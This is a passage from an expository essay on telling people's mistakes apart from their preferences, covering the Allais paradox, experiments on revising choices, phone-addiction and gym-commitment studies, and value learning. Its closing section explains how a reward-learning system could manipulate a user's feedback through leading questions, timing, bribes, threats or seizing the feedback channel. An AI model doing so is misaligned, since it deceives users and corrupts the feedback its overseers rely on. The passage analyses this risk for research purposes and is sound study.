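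A learner would gain more from hearing how Savage corrected his error than from hearing that he had made one. Let u(1) and u(5) be the value he places on $1 million and $5 million, and count nothing as 0. Preferring A to B requires 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5), and preferring D to C requires the opposite, so no values fit both preferences. Savage became consistent by switching from D to C, which implies that $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to him as $1 million. He could also have corrected his mistake by switching from A to B, which would imply that $5 million is worth more than 1.1 times as much to him as $1 million.

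Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about a person who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. The person must give up at least one of these choices to have consistent preferences, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. They conclude that Savage's reasoning was coherent but doesn't support economists who claim to find consistent preferences beneath people's errors.

Allais didn't think there was an error to correct. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais meant his gambles as an argument about how a rational person would choose, not a demonstration of how real people do. One defense of choosing A and D is that "nothing" isn't the same result in both pairs. Someone who turns down a certain million and ends up with nothing will be disappointed, while someone who loses with D would probably have lost anyway.

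Suppose $5 million is worth 1.11 times as much to you as $1 million. You will then prefer D to C, by 0.111 to 0.110. You will also prefer A to B if the disappointment is worse for you than losing a tenth of the million's value. If Savage felt this way at lunch, his first answers were right and his later correction was a mistake.

### Revising the choice or the rule

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the dispute in 1974, in the work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite against relying on people's view of their own rationality. They asked people to choose between gambles like these, gave them an argument against their choices, and then let them choose again. Many people still broke the sure-thing principle after reading the case for it. The experiment had only 29 participants, who chose between imaginary sums, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues,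 2026) reports that later experiments with real payments found the same.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people question the rule as well as the choice. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first decided whether they wanted certain rules to choose between lotteries for them. One rule, transitivity, picks lottery A over lottery C if you prefer A to B and B to C. Another, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, sticks with the lottery you picked out of three when one of the others is removed. A third, independence, is closely related to the sure-thing principle.

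On average, about 85% of participants wanted a given rule to choose for them. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks the third lottery over the first. Only about 11% accepted these.

Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had picked these lotteries because people tend to break the rules when choosing between them. Wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't help participants follow it. They broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they hadn't accepted 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

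Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck later repeated the procedure online with 500 people, but only for independence.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both alone | Changed choices to fit the *opposite* rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
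| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 31% |

The last column covers people who had accepted an opposite rule and then broken it. The remaining cases in each row were mostly people who changed something but remained inconsistent.

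Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit the rule. When people revised anything to become consistent, they changed their choices about four times out of five. This is good evidence for the two simplest rules, since people changed their choices far more readily to fit those rules than to fit their opposites.

Revising a choice is much weaker evidence for independence, the rule Savage and Allais disagreed about. Online participants were as ready to change their choices to fit a nonsensical rule as to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck think this is partly because choices were noisier online, and they add that revisions for the two rules were already fairly similar in the laboratory. They may be right, but a learner that watches one person revise one choice can't tell whether the person saw a reason to revise it or just went along with what was on the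 screen.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online participants a test made up of questions with a tempting wrong answer, and those who scored above average were more likely to drop the independence rule. Of the above-average scorers, 27% changed their choices to fit the rule and 30% dropped it, compared with 36% and 17% of the below-average scorers. People who changed their choices took 28 seconds to make their first click, while those who dropped the rule took 41 seconds. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that quick responses may reflect a strong preference for the rule, and slow ones indifference or confusion. But the slower people may instead have thought about the rule and found something wrong with it.

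One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had changed all of them to follow the rule. This person may have used the rule to break ties. If so, the original choices were no worse than the revised ones, and a learner that recorded them as mistakes would infer a preference that wasn't there.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. They found that the original calculations were correct, but that people were reliably more willing to change their choices for the real rule than for its opposite with only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller. Bayle and colleagues think people may fail to notice when they break the more complicated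 rules, even when someone points it out. For one of the remaining rules, consistency, the reason may be a lack of data. People changed their choices in 79% of the cases where they broke this rule, but there were only seven cases for its opposite to compare with.

Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment. They left out the opposite rules, because such nonsensical rules might have made the real ones look better than they are. They called the rules "choice assistants" and displayed the lotteries so that people could easily see what they would miss by choosing either one. They also let everyone revise their answers. In the original experiment, only people who had accepted a rule could revise choices that broke it, which left out anyone who rejected the rule from the start and broke it on principle.

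Herweg and colleagues counted a broken rule as a mistake if the person later changed their choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. Nearly 70% of the violations that clearly fit one definition were intentional. They could classify only about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke one by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose.

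These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they appear to. The four-in-five figure excludes everyone who changed nothing, and the 70% figure excludes those whose answers were hard to interpret. Herweg and colleagues also chose lotteries that give people a sensible motive for breaking the rules. Still, they found more intentional violations than mistakes even for transitivity, which 83% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants had wanted to follow. Whether breaking a rule counts as a mistake seems to depend on the rule, the lotteries, and how the experimenter presents them.

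### Irrational, and happy to repeat it

In more than a third of Nielsen and Rehbeck's cases, people changed nothing. They still wanted the rule to determine their choices and still wanted the choices that broke it. Some of them were probably tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to exempt a decision from a rule, the share who changed nothing rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. But fatigue can't easily explain the 33% at the first opportunity. Perhaps these people accepted the rule in general and wanted an exception, as someone may believe in saving money and still buy a round of drinks.

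One pair of lotteries that Herweg and colleagues used shows why a person might want an exception. The columns give the chance of each result.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first also has a 42% chance of paying €9, and the second a 38% chance, so choosing the second costs 36 cents on average. But anyone who takes the first has a 20% chance of winning nothing and knowing that they could have had €30. With the second, the most they can miss out on is €21. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries but prizes a third as large, in pounds, 42% of 90 people chose the second.

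Some of them may have misread the table, since this was the one rule for which Herweg and colleagues did not find significantly more intentional violations than mistakes. But someone who would gladly pay 36 cents to avoid a nasty surprise has chosen well. A learner whose reward function contains only money would record that choice as an error and choose the first lottery for them next time. Such a person wants to avoid regret itself, so a learner that treats regret only as a sign of past mistakes will be wrong about what they want.

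People can also call a choice irrational without wanting to change it. Suppose Maya pays €15 whenever she flies to avoid sitting in row 13, though she knows the number is harmless. When she says "I know it's irrational", she may mean that she wishes she hadn't paid. Or she may mean that nothing about the aeroplane justifies the fee, even though three calm hours are worth €15 to her. A program that books her flights should stop paying the fee only if she means the first.

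A learner could avoid this ambiguity by asking Maya whether she wants the next booking to be different, rather than whether the last one was rational. Her answer would be more useful, even if she had no opinion about rationality.

### Deciding what doesn't matter

A person who breaks a rule on purpose often disagrees with the experimenter about what is relevant. The same disagreement can arise over which behaviour counts as a bias. People see a bias when a random number changes what a buyer will pay, but not when a public insult from the seller does.

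*Normative assumptions* explains these judgements by the stories that people tell about themselves. In these stories, a few strong emotions such as shame and joy are genuine sources of what we want, while small, isolated preferences are quirks that we could lose without becoming different people. In anchoring experiments, the buyer feels no strong emotion and the anchor is a meaningless number, so the change in the price they will pay looks like an error. The post concedes that people from another culture might tell other stories and draw the line between wants and quirks differently.

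We can't separate mistakes from preferences by logic alone. Nobody can defend preferences that contradict one another, but we can find a contradiction only after deciding that two situations are the same in every way that matters. Someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't contradicting themselves, because the time of day matters to what people want to eat. Savage and Allais disagreed about whether losing with B is the same as losing with D, and we can't settle that with the sure-thing principle.

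Economists often use a money pump to argue that inconsistent preferences are irrational. Suppose Maya prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will always pay €1 to swap a drink for one she likes better. Starting with tea, she pays to swap it for juice, then the juice for coffee, and the coffee for tea. She now has tea again but is €3 poorer, and she could repeat these trades until her money runs out.

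A commenter on the post replies that this shows Maya is irrational only if she gets nothing out of the swapping. If she enjoys it, she has bought €3 worth of entertainment. Similarly, someone who didn't know that people enjoy coffee might think a café was pumping money out of its regular customers. The argument depends on what Maya cares about, which a record of her swaps doesn't contain.

Maya could supply the missing fact by saying "I don't enjoy the swapping", but not by saying "I'm being irrational". Similarly, a buyer might say "I don't want a random number to affect what I pay". A learner could then require the inferred reward function to imply the same price whatever number the buyer has heard. This requirement rules out many reward functions, but it doesn't determine the right price. If the buyer offers €8 after hearing a low number and €20 after hearing a high one, it implies that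 at least one offer is wrong but gives no reason to prefer either offer or their average.

### Discovering wants or defining them

So far we have mostly treated "that was a mistake" as evidence about a reward function that Maya has whether or not she makes that judgement. When we say she identifies her lapses correctly 75% of the time, we assume there is a fact about which lunches were lapses. On another view, there was no such fact before she judged them, and her judgement helps to create one.

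Armstrong argues for something close to the second view in *Learning values, or defining them?*, using two examples. Nobody has searched the space between the orbits of Earth and Mars for a teapot, but either there is one or there isn't. The second example is Argentina's win over England at the 1986 World Cup, where the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona scored with his hand. People can know everything relevant about that match and still disagree about who properly won, because the answer depends on whether "winning" means getting the official result or scoring more goals within the rules.

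Armstrong thinks most proposed methods for learning values define a reward function, as in the football question, though their inventors describe them as searches for one that already exists, like the teapot. He thinks this affects how people respond to a strange result. Someone who believes in a true reward function will try to make the method more accurate, while someone who sees the method as a definition will ask whether people should accept what it produces. He also says that even if a true reward function exists, nobody has yet defined it well enough to check whether a method is getting closer to it.

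Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, distinguishes two problems a learner may face. Values are contradictory when a person holds two firm views that conflict, such as enjoying food and wanting to be thin. They are underdefined when a person has no strong view and their answer depends on how the question is phrased. He sees no sharp boundary between the two, since underdefined values become contradictory as the conflicting views grow firmer.

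A commenter on this post argues that there is something to discover about what we want. He suggests that our preferences look messy because we are bad at predicting and judging consequences. If you could live for a while with choice A and then with choice B, your preference would become much firmer and harder to manipulate. He also thinks it is sensible to change your values in response to experience, such as by caring more about your weight after overeating makes you ill.

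This is the most attractive version of the evidence view, and it is probably right for most everyday choices. Maya could eat cake for a month and fruit for a month, and her opinion afterwards would deserve more trust than her guess at the counter. It works less well for choices that change the chooser. Someone who has lived for ten years as a parent and ten years without children might give a different answer depending on which came first. Treating that person's verdict as the truth about what the original person wanted means choosing a definition of wanting, though many people might accept that definition.

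The definition view can't treat everything people say as correct. In the choice-blindness experiments described earlier, people defended options they had rejected. If Maya wrongly believes, because of a faulty log, that she ate cake on Thursday and calls it a lapse, her remark doesn't make her real choice, fruit, a mistake. A sensible definition therefore has to require, for example, that she knows what she did and has understood the question.

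Once someone has chosen the conditions, the two views are compatible. The answers Maya would give under those conditions define what counts as a mistake, and her everyday answers are evidence of it. A figure such as 75% then has a clear meaning, because it compares the two sets of answers. But choosing the conditions still requires a normative assumption, because no amount of data about Maya can show which ones to choose.

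The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a definition, quoted by Dietrich and colleagues, on which behaviour is rational for a particular person if they don't wish to change it "when confronted with the analysis". By this definition, Savage's first answers were irrational for him, but the same answers are rational for someone who hears the case for the sure-thing principle and still doesn't want to change them. The definition doesn't require a hidden reward function, and researchers can apply it by asking people whether they want to change their choices, which is roughly what Herweg and colleagues did.

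However, this definition counts people as rational if they keep their choice because they didn't understand the analysis, and as irrational if they give in to a bad argument. The online participants seem to have done the latter when they changed their choices to suit a nonsensical rule. Dietrich and colleagues take "the analysis" to mean one based on classical decision theory, which would exclude that rule. But then people's choices are tested only against arguments from that theory, and Allais could object that his own arguments are left out.

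### Wanting to want something else

Perhaps Maya's own wants can settle the matter without an outside theory. Armstrong distinguishes between enjoying food and wanting to be someone who enjoys food. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, and some have argued that what a person really wants is whatever they want to be moved by. On this view, if Maya craves cake but wishes she didn't, the craving is something that happens to her, so it belongs in the planner and not in the reward function. When she calls a lunch a mistake, she may be telling us which of her desires she endorses.

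This describes many cases of temptation well, but a learner shouldn't act on a second-order desire as if it had already come true. Suppose Maya wishes she weren't superstitious about row 13. If the anxiety of sitting there would still be as bad for her as losing €20, paying €15 to avoid it leaves her the equivalent of €5 better off. Without the superstition, she would save the €15. Her wish is a good reason to help her get over the fear, but it doesn't justify seating her in row 13 while she still has it.

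It is also unclear why second-order desires should be decisive. Maya may want to stop wanting cake only because she has read too many magazines about dieting, and she may wish that she didn't care what they print. This would be a third-order desire, and there might be a fourth. A desire doesn't gain special authority by being about another desire, so critics have suggested that a person's judgments about what is worth having matter instead.

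On this view, "that was a mistake" expresses a judgement that the cake wasn't worth it. But people can judge something worthwhile without much wanting it. Someone may think opera is better than pop music and still be glad that the radio is playing pop. A learner that filled their evenings with opera would be following their judgement at the expense of their enjoyment. Another proposal keeps second-order desires but counts only what people would want to want after imagining, as fully as they can, what it would be like to have it. This is similar to living in both worlds before choosing between them, and has the same problem when the experience changes the person.

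Armstrong treats enjoyment as one preference among others and lets people's preferences about their preferences decide how much it should count. This gives sensible results when those higher-order preferences are settled. But some people wish on Monday that they were more disciplined and on Friday that they were more relaxed, and for them the original problem recurs among their higher-order preferences.

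### Is there one reward function to find?

On either the evidence view or the definition view, we might assume that we will end up with a single reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this is often a mistake, because people work out their preferences from several values that may have no common scale. It gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and still not consider the two equally good.

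A small change to one option can test for this. If the person valued the two countries exactly equally, an extra €100 for moving should decide the matter. For most people, it wouldn't. They prefer moving with €100 to moving without it, but they don't prefer moving with €100 to staying. No reward function can represent these preferences, because it has to give staying a single number. If neither version of moving is better or worse than staying, both must have that same number, even though the person prefers the one with €100.

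If Maya moves and later calls it a mistake, a learner with a single reward function will conclude that she ranked staying higher. But she might have said the same thing if she had stayed. Either choice meant giving up something important, and her regret may be about that loss. The paper suggests alternatives such as giving each option a range of values, which would let a learner leave some pairs unranked.

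The paper also models a decision in three steps. People evaluate the options by each of their values, then weigh those values against one another where they can, and then act. If Maya calls eating a slice of cake a mistake, the error may have occurred at any of these steps. She may have thought the cake was fresh when it was stale, given her health less weight than she would now, or decided on fruit and taken the cake anyway. She acted on an impulse against her own preference at the time only in the third case. In the first case she needs better information about the cake, and a learner that offered her fruit from then on would have inferred her preferences incorrectly.

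The objection to a single reward function is weaker for small choices. The paper accepts that reward functions can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Most people do this without much trouble when choosing lunch, and Maya's taste for cake and fruit may fit on one scale even if her views on freedom and security don't.

The paper recommends deciding which choices reveal what people care about by assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, many apparent biases are reasonable shortcuts. The paper argues that this may avoid the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity, since it favours explanations on which people are trying to achieve something and sometimes fall short. The paper openly presents this as a normative advantage, and the assumption is indeed normative.

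The assumption also gives more weight to choices that people make after longer deliberation. In Savage's case, this favours his correction over his answers at lunch. But in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, the people who dropped the rule and kept their original choices took longer. A learner that treats the extra time as a sign of thought should favour their decision to drop the rule over Savage's correction, but one that treats it as a sign of confusion should give more weight to the people who quickly changed their choices.

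## How have economists turned self-reported mistakes into estimates of what people want?

Someone proposing a tax on soft drinks needs a numerical estimate of how much people would drink if they made no mistakes, even if there is no agreement yet on whether quick or slow judgements deserve more trust. Economists have produced such estimates for several everyday temptations, starting from remarks much like Maya's about her mornings. In *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the economist Hunt Allcott says that many people complain of being on social media too much and feeling addicted, and that his research tries to quantify that idea.

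### A mistake as a hidden discount

A temptation to buy more of something has the same effect on sales as a discount. Suppose Maya drinks 10 litres of cola a month at $1 a litre, and would drink 7 if she always followed her considered wishes. Suppose also that her price elasticity is 1.4, which means that a 1% rise in price cuts her drinking by 1.4%. An economist can then work out what discount would take her from 7 litres to 10:

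bias = price × ln(10/7) / elasticity = $1 × 0.36 / 1.4 ≈ $0.25 a litre

Maya behaves as if each litre cost about 25 cents less than it does, and a tax of 25 cents would bring her back to roughly 7 litres. The formula is an approximation. The figure is 21 cents if her demand follows a straight line and 29 cents if her elasticity is 1.4 at every price.

Maya only has to say how much she would drink without the impulse. Economists then use her response to prices to estimate the impulse's strength, so she doesn't have to rate it herself, which people do poorly. If she would really drink 8 litres, the bias falls to 16 cents. If her elasticity is 0.7, it rises to 51 cents, because someone who responds less to prices needs a bigger discount to change how much she drinks.

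The figure of 7 litres could come from Maya herself or from people of similar age, income and tastes who say they never drink more than they should. Using the comparison group assumes that people who report a problem differ from those who don't in self-control, but not in how much they enjoy cola. If they also enjoy it more, the economist will count some of that enjoyment as error. The comparison also assumes that people who report no problem have none. If they are merely unaware of it, they drink too much as well, and the estimate of error is too low.

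### Pricing the temptation to scroll

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021) measured what people would do without temptation by giving them a tool to resist it. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They initially averaged 153 minutes a day on these six.

In the model, a person places some value on an hour of scrolling when considering it in advance. At the moment of use, temptation adds a fixed amount to that value, much as Maya's impulse added to the reward gap between cake and fruit. The economists estimated this added amount by comparing three quantities.

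| Quantity | How the economists measured it | Compared with actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | The app recorded it | – |
| Predicted use | People forecast it, with a small payment for accuracy | 6 minutes a day lower |
| Desired use | A random group could set daily limits in advance | 24 minutes a day lower |

Changes to the limits took effect the next day, so a person who wanted another half-hour of Facebook couldn't raise that day's limit. But most people could postpone the limit, usually after a short delay. The 24-minute figure is the difference between people with and without access to the limits in the first three weeks.

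To convert minutes into dollars, the economists needed to know how people respond to a price, so they offered another random group the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. If demand is linear, a change of 24 minutes corresponds to 24/56 of $2.50, or about $1.09 an hour. Temptation therefore has the same effect as a subsidy of $1.09 for each hour on these apps, and a tax of that size would cut use to the level people would choose in advance. By the same conversion, the 6 minutes that people failed to predict are worth about 27 cents an hour, so they underestimated their temptation by a quarter.

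Those 24 minutes are only 16% of 153, but the study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use. Habit accounts for the difference. People who had been paid to cut down still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. In the model, this decline implies that, over the long run, each minute of regular use sustains about half a minute more through habit. Removing 24 minutes of temptation therefore removes another 12 minutes of habitual use, then another 6, and so on until the total reaches 48 minutes, or 31% of 153.

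The habit calculation doubles the estimate, but one piece of evidence counts against the calculation. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as old habits faded. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments.

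Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that the limits removed temptation completely, but if they removed only half of it, the true figure would be $2.18 an hour. If people had always kept to the limits they set on Facebook, browsers, YouTube and Instagram, they would have used them about 44 minutes a day less than before. Counting all of those minutes as temptation gives nearly $2 an hour. The economists' own alternative methods give between about $1 and $3 an hour, and most of them imply that temptation accounts for more than 31% of use.

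The participants chose to take part, the experiment ran during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Only 5% had previously used an app to limit their phone use, so an economist who judged demand for self-control by the use of such apps would have found very little.

What people would pay for the limits provides a check on the method. The model implies that temptation costs the average user about $4.62 over three weeks, since the unwanted time is worth little to them either way. When the economists offered people a choice between money and keeping the limits for three weeks, people gave up $4.20 on average to keep them. The agreement is encouraging because the two figures come from different questions, although both depend on people's own view of what the limits do for them. In a policy summary,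 the Hamilton Project (2026) still relies on the same 2020 experiment to attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction.

### Paying to exercise less

Phone limits are an example of commitment, in which people restrict their own future choices. Economists often treat a wish for commitment as evidence that people know they have a self-control problem, since someone who expects to choose well has no reason to limit their options. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this inference on 1,248 members of an American gym.

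Members could take $80 outright or a contract that paid $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The contract never paid more than the outright offer, so its only apparent attraction was the pressure to exercise. It was chosen by 49% of members, compared with 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16. Random assignment to the 12-visit payment also raised attendance by about 3.5 visits. Most researchers would have concluded that many people know they exercise too little and benefit from committing to do more.

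But the researchers also offered contracts that paid $80 only if the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose these, and it is hard to see why people who want help getting to the gym would pay for an incentive to stay away. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. The researchers rule out the simplest explanation, that people confused the two kinds of contract.

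People may feel that the experimenter wants them to accept, or they may misjudge what a contract is worth to them. Misjudgements can distort yes-or-no choices even when they cancel out on average. Suppose a contract is worth −$5 to every member, but half overestimate its value by $10 and half underestimate it by $10. The half who overestimate will accept, though nobody should want the contract. The members' valuations still average −$5, so an economist who had asked them how much the contract was worth would have got the right answer.

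Carrera and colleagues therefore measured how much money members would give up for a higher payment per visit. Suppose a member expects to visit 8 times and the researchers raise her payment by 10 cents per visit. If she is happy with her habits, the rise should be worth about 80 cents to her, because any additional visit it prompts is one she was almost indifferent about. If she would give up $1 for the rise, the other 20 cents measure how much she values being pushed to go. On average, members valued the push at between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit. Unlike members' decisions about the contracts, this measure was related to other signs that they understood their own self-control problems.

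Members who learned how often they had gone in the past, and that people at this gym tend to overestimate their future visits, put a higher value on being pushed to go. But they accepted fewer contracts for more visits, presumably because they now saw how likely they were to fail and lose the $80. If Maya turns down a contract to run every morning, a learner can't tell whether she thinks she doesn't need it or knows she would break it.

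The same problem can ruin a commitment that people design for themselves. In a savings experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income clients chose a savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Fifty-five percent defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to keep them saving. They seem to have known that they had trouble saving but misjudged how much.

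People underestimate their problems by different proportions in different settings, so an economist can't apply one correction to all of them. The phone users recognised about three quarters of their temptation. At the moment of choice, the gym members gave future benefits 55% of the weight they gave them from a distance, though they had expected to give them 84%. So they recognised 16 of the 45 missing percentage points, or a little over a third. Even for one activity, this depends on what people have recently heard. Telling members about their past visits raised the proportion they recognised from 30% to 49%.

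Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why the doubts about gym contracts apply less to phone limits. Their participants kept setting limits for twelve weeks, while people in the gym study accepted an unfamiliar contract once. Participants' valuations of a payment for cutting down, a method similar to the one Carrera and colleagues prefer, implied an even larger self-control problem. People who set tight limits were also more likely to report addiction and a wish to cut down, whereas interest in the gym contracts was unrelated to other measures of self-control.

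These are good replies to the worry about noise, since random errors wouldn't persist for weeks or agree with one another. They are less convincing about social pressure, because someone eager to please the researchers might report addiction, set tight limits and value the payments highly. But that probably doesn't explain why 78% still had limits that would have reduced their use in the final weeks, after the surveys ended. I am more confident that people wanted to reduce their phone use than I am in the exact number of minutes.

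### Which choices count as mistakes?

Behavioural welfare economics tries to determine what makes people better off when their choices contain errors, so it needs a rule for deciding which choices to set aside. In the phone study, the rule is part of the definition of a self-control problem, which is consuming more than one would have chosen in advance. If someone sets a limit on Sunday and wants to keep scrolling past it on Tuesday, Tuesday's choice is therefore the mistake by definition.

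One could instead trust the judgement people make while scrolling. Perhaps people planning their week forget how dull a Tuesday evening can be, and only know what half an hour of videos is worth when they are watching them. The limits would then be the mistake, the same recordings and payments would show no overuse, and the $1.09 would measure how much people undervalue scrolling when they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this ambiguity, which here changes what a dollar estimate means. Random assignment establishes how the limits and payments affected people's behaviour, but it can't show which of the two judgements to believe.

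Other evidence partly supports the planners. People with limits were less likely to say afterwards that they had used their phones for longer than intended or lost sleep because of them. However, the limits had no statistically detectable effect on a general index of well-being. The payments improved it slightly, mostly because people could concentrate better. Neither the limits nor the payments measurably changed people's happiness or life satisfaction. If the planners are right about the 24 minutes, the benefit seems to be modest.

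A more cautious rule would avoid choosing between the two judgements by ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. This rule can't rank Maya's lunches, because she takes cake on some days and fruit on others, but it can rank most phone use. If temptation adds $1.09 to the value of every hour, an hour that is worth $3 on the sofa is worth $1.91 in advance, so it is worth having by both judgements. The judgements conflict only for time worth less than $1.09 an hour on the sofa, which in the simple version of the model, without habits, is the last 24 minutes of use each day. Under the cautious rule, most of people's time on these apps would therefore count as worth having, but the rule couldn't determine whether the time that a tax or a limit is meant to remove is worth having.

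The case for setting a choice aside is stronger when the person got a fact wrong. Suppose a gym member accepts the 12-visit contract because she expects to go 14 times, and then goes 9 times. She loses $80 that she wanted when she signed and still wants now. We can call the contract a mistake without deciding whether her plans or her impulses express what she really wants. We only have to decide that she would have refused it if she had known how often she would go.

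In the phone study, only 27 cents of the $1.09 an hour came from temptation that people had failed to foresee, and this is the only part that the recordings can show to be an error of fact. The other 82 cents came from temptation that people expected and gave in to anyway. An economist who set aside only factual errors would still learn that people underestimate their future use, but wouldn't get an estimate of how much they overuse their phones.

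Estimates of a policy's value also depend on such rules. Carrera and colleagues calculate that people who accepted the contracts for more visits were on average about $8 to $19 worse off, depending on the target. Some missed the target and forfeited the $80. Others put off going until the end of the four weeks, then went too often to avoid losing the money. The calculation values the long-run benefit of each visit at $9.66, the members' own valuation as inferred from their decisions about payments, and treats their tendency to discount that benefit when deciding whether to go as an error. Under those assumptions, the researchers recommend a subsidy of $7.54 per visit instead of contracts. Someone who thought members' reluctance to go fairly reflected how unpleasant exercise is would recommend a smaller subsidy, or none.

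### Better off by whose judgement?

Economists who don't want to impose their own values often say that a policy should make people better off as judged by the people themselves. This standard lets economists avoid choosing a rule only if people have a definite judgement to consult. Savage's case is a reason to doubt that they always do.

The phone users gave several judgements that don't quite agree. Before the experiment, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly all the others said they used them too much, and would ideally have cut their use by 34% on average. Across all users, the ideal cut was about a fifth. When they set limits, they aimed to cut at least 44 minutes a day on the six apps, but they postponed some of the limits and achieved about half of that. Someone who sets a one-hour limit, postpones it for ten minutes and later says an hour would have been ideal has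 judged the same ten minutes three times.

A defender of the standard can reply that people may have definite ideals but be bad at acting on them. The payments allow a rough test. People didn't noticeably switch to other apps, so the 56-minute reduction cut their total phone time by about 17%, from an average of 333 minutes. If everyone had a fixed ideal, the average wish to cut down should have fallen by about 16 percentage points, from 20% to 4%, but it fell by about 9.

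So the answers do respond to real changes in use, which they wouldn't if people said "a bit less" however much they used their phones. But they moved only a little over half as far as they would have if people's ideals were fixed. Some people may have lowered their ideals once they saw that they could manage with less. Or people who were content with their phone use at the start may have stayed content when the payments reduced it, which would mean they have a range of acceptable amounts instead of a single ideal. A range would still be enough to show that someone who spends six hours a day on their phone and wants to spend between three and four is using it too much, but it wouldn't be precise enough to set an exact tax.

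Even if people have a fixed ideal for their screen time this month, that ideal might change after they live with it for a year. Allcott and colleagues decline to estimate the full effect on welfare because their data don't show whether a habit in itself makes life better or worse. They point out that after a longer period with less screen time, people might find more peace of mind, or might regret losing touch with friends and family.

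## What happens when the learning system can influence the judgement it learns from?

A learning system can have a stake in how Maya judges herself. If it infers her reward function from those judgements, and its score depends on how well it satisfies the inferred function, some judgements will give it a higher score than others. The economists who studied phone use had no such stake, because they earned nothing extra if people wished to cut down by fifty minutes a day rather than ten.

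### A question worth three points

Suppose Maya has been working most weekends, and a system that plans her free time has to infer whether she values the work or would rather play. The two are equally likely. The system is scored by whichever reward function it infers. It can earn 4 points if it infers "work", because it can do little to help with her job, and 10 if it infers "play", because outings are easy to arrange.

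If the system asks "What would you like your weekends to be for?", Maya answers truthfully, and the system earns 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 on average. It could instead ask "Don't you think it was a mistake to give up all those weekends?" If Maya says yes to this whatever she values, the system always concludes "play" and earns 10. To see what Maya gets, assume an outing is worth nothing to her when she would rather be working.

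| Question | What the system earns | What Maya gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7 | 7 |
| Leading | 10 | 5 |

The leading question earns the system 3 more points and costs Maya 2, and the system's own records show only the gain. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe human feedback in this situation as an optimisation target. They define the value of a policy for such a system as

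value = Σ P(h | policy) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h)

Here h is the full history of what the system did and observed, including Maya's answers. The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. As in any reinforcement learning, the policy affects how much reward the system collects. But it also affects which reward function the history supports, and the system gets equal credit for either kind of improvement.

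If a system tries different wordings and training reinforces the ones that lead to high scores, it will learn to ask leading questions, even without a plan to deceive anyone. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists subtler methods that a capable system could find, such as choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, and exploiting ambiguous words. In the extreme case, the system could bribe or threaten the person, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself.

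If Maya would say yes to the system's question whatever she values, her yes carries no information, and a good learner would still consider work and play equally likely. It would then arrange outings and expect a reward of only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the neutral question, at 7, would be the better choice. The system goes wrong because it applies the rule "when Maya calls a choice a mistake, it was one" however it obtained her answer. To correct the rule, it needs to know how Maya's answers depend on the wording as well as on what she wants. That dependence is part of her planner, and the system can't infer it from her behaviour alone.

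### Rigging and influence

Armstrong and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of learning process.

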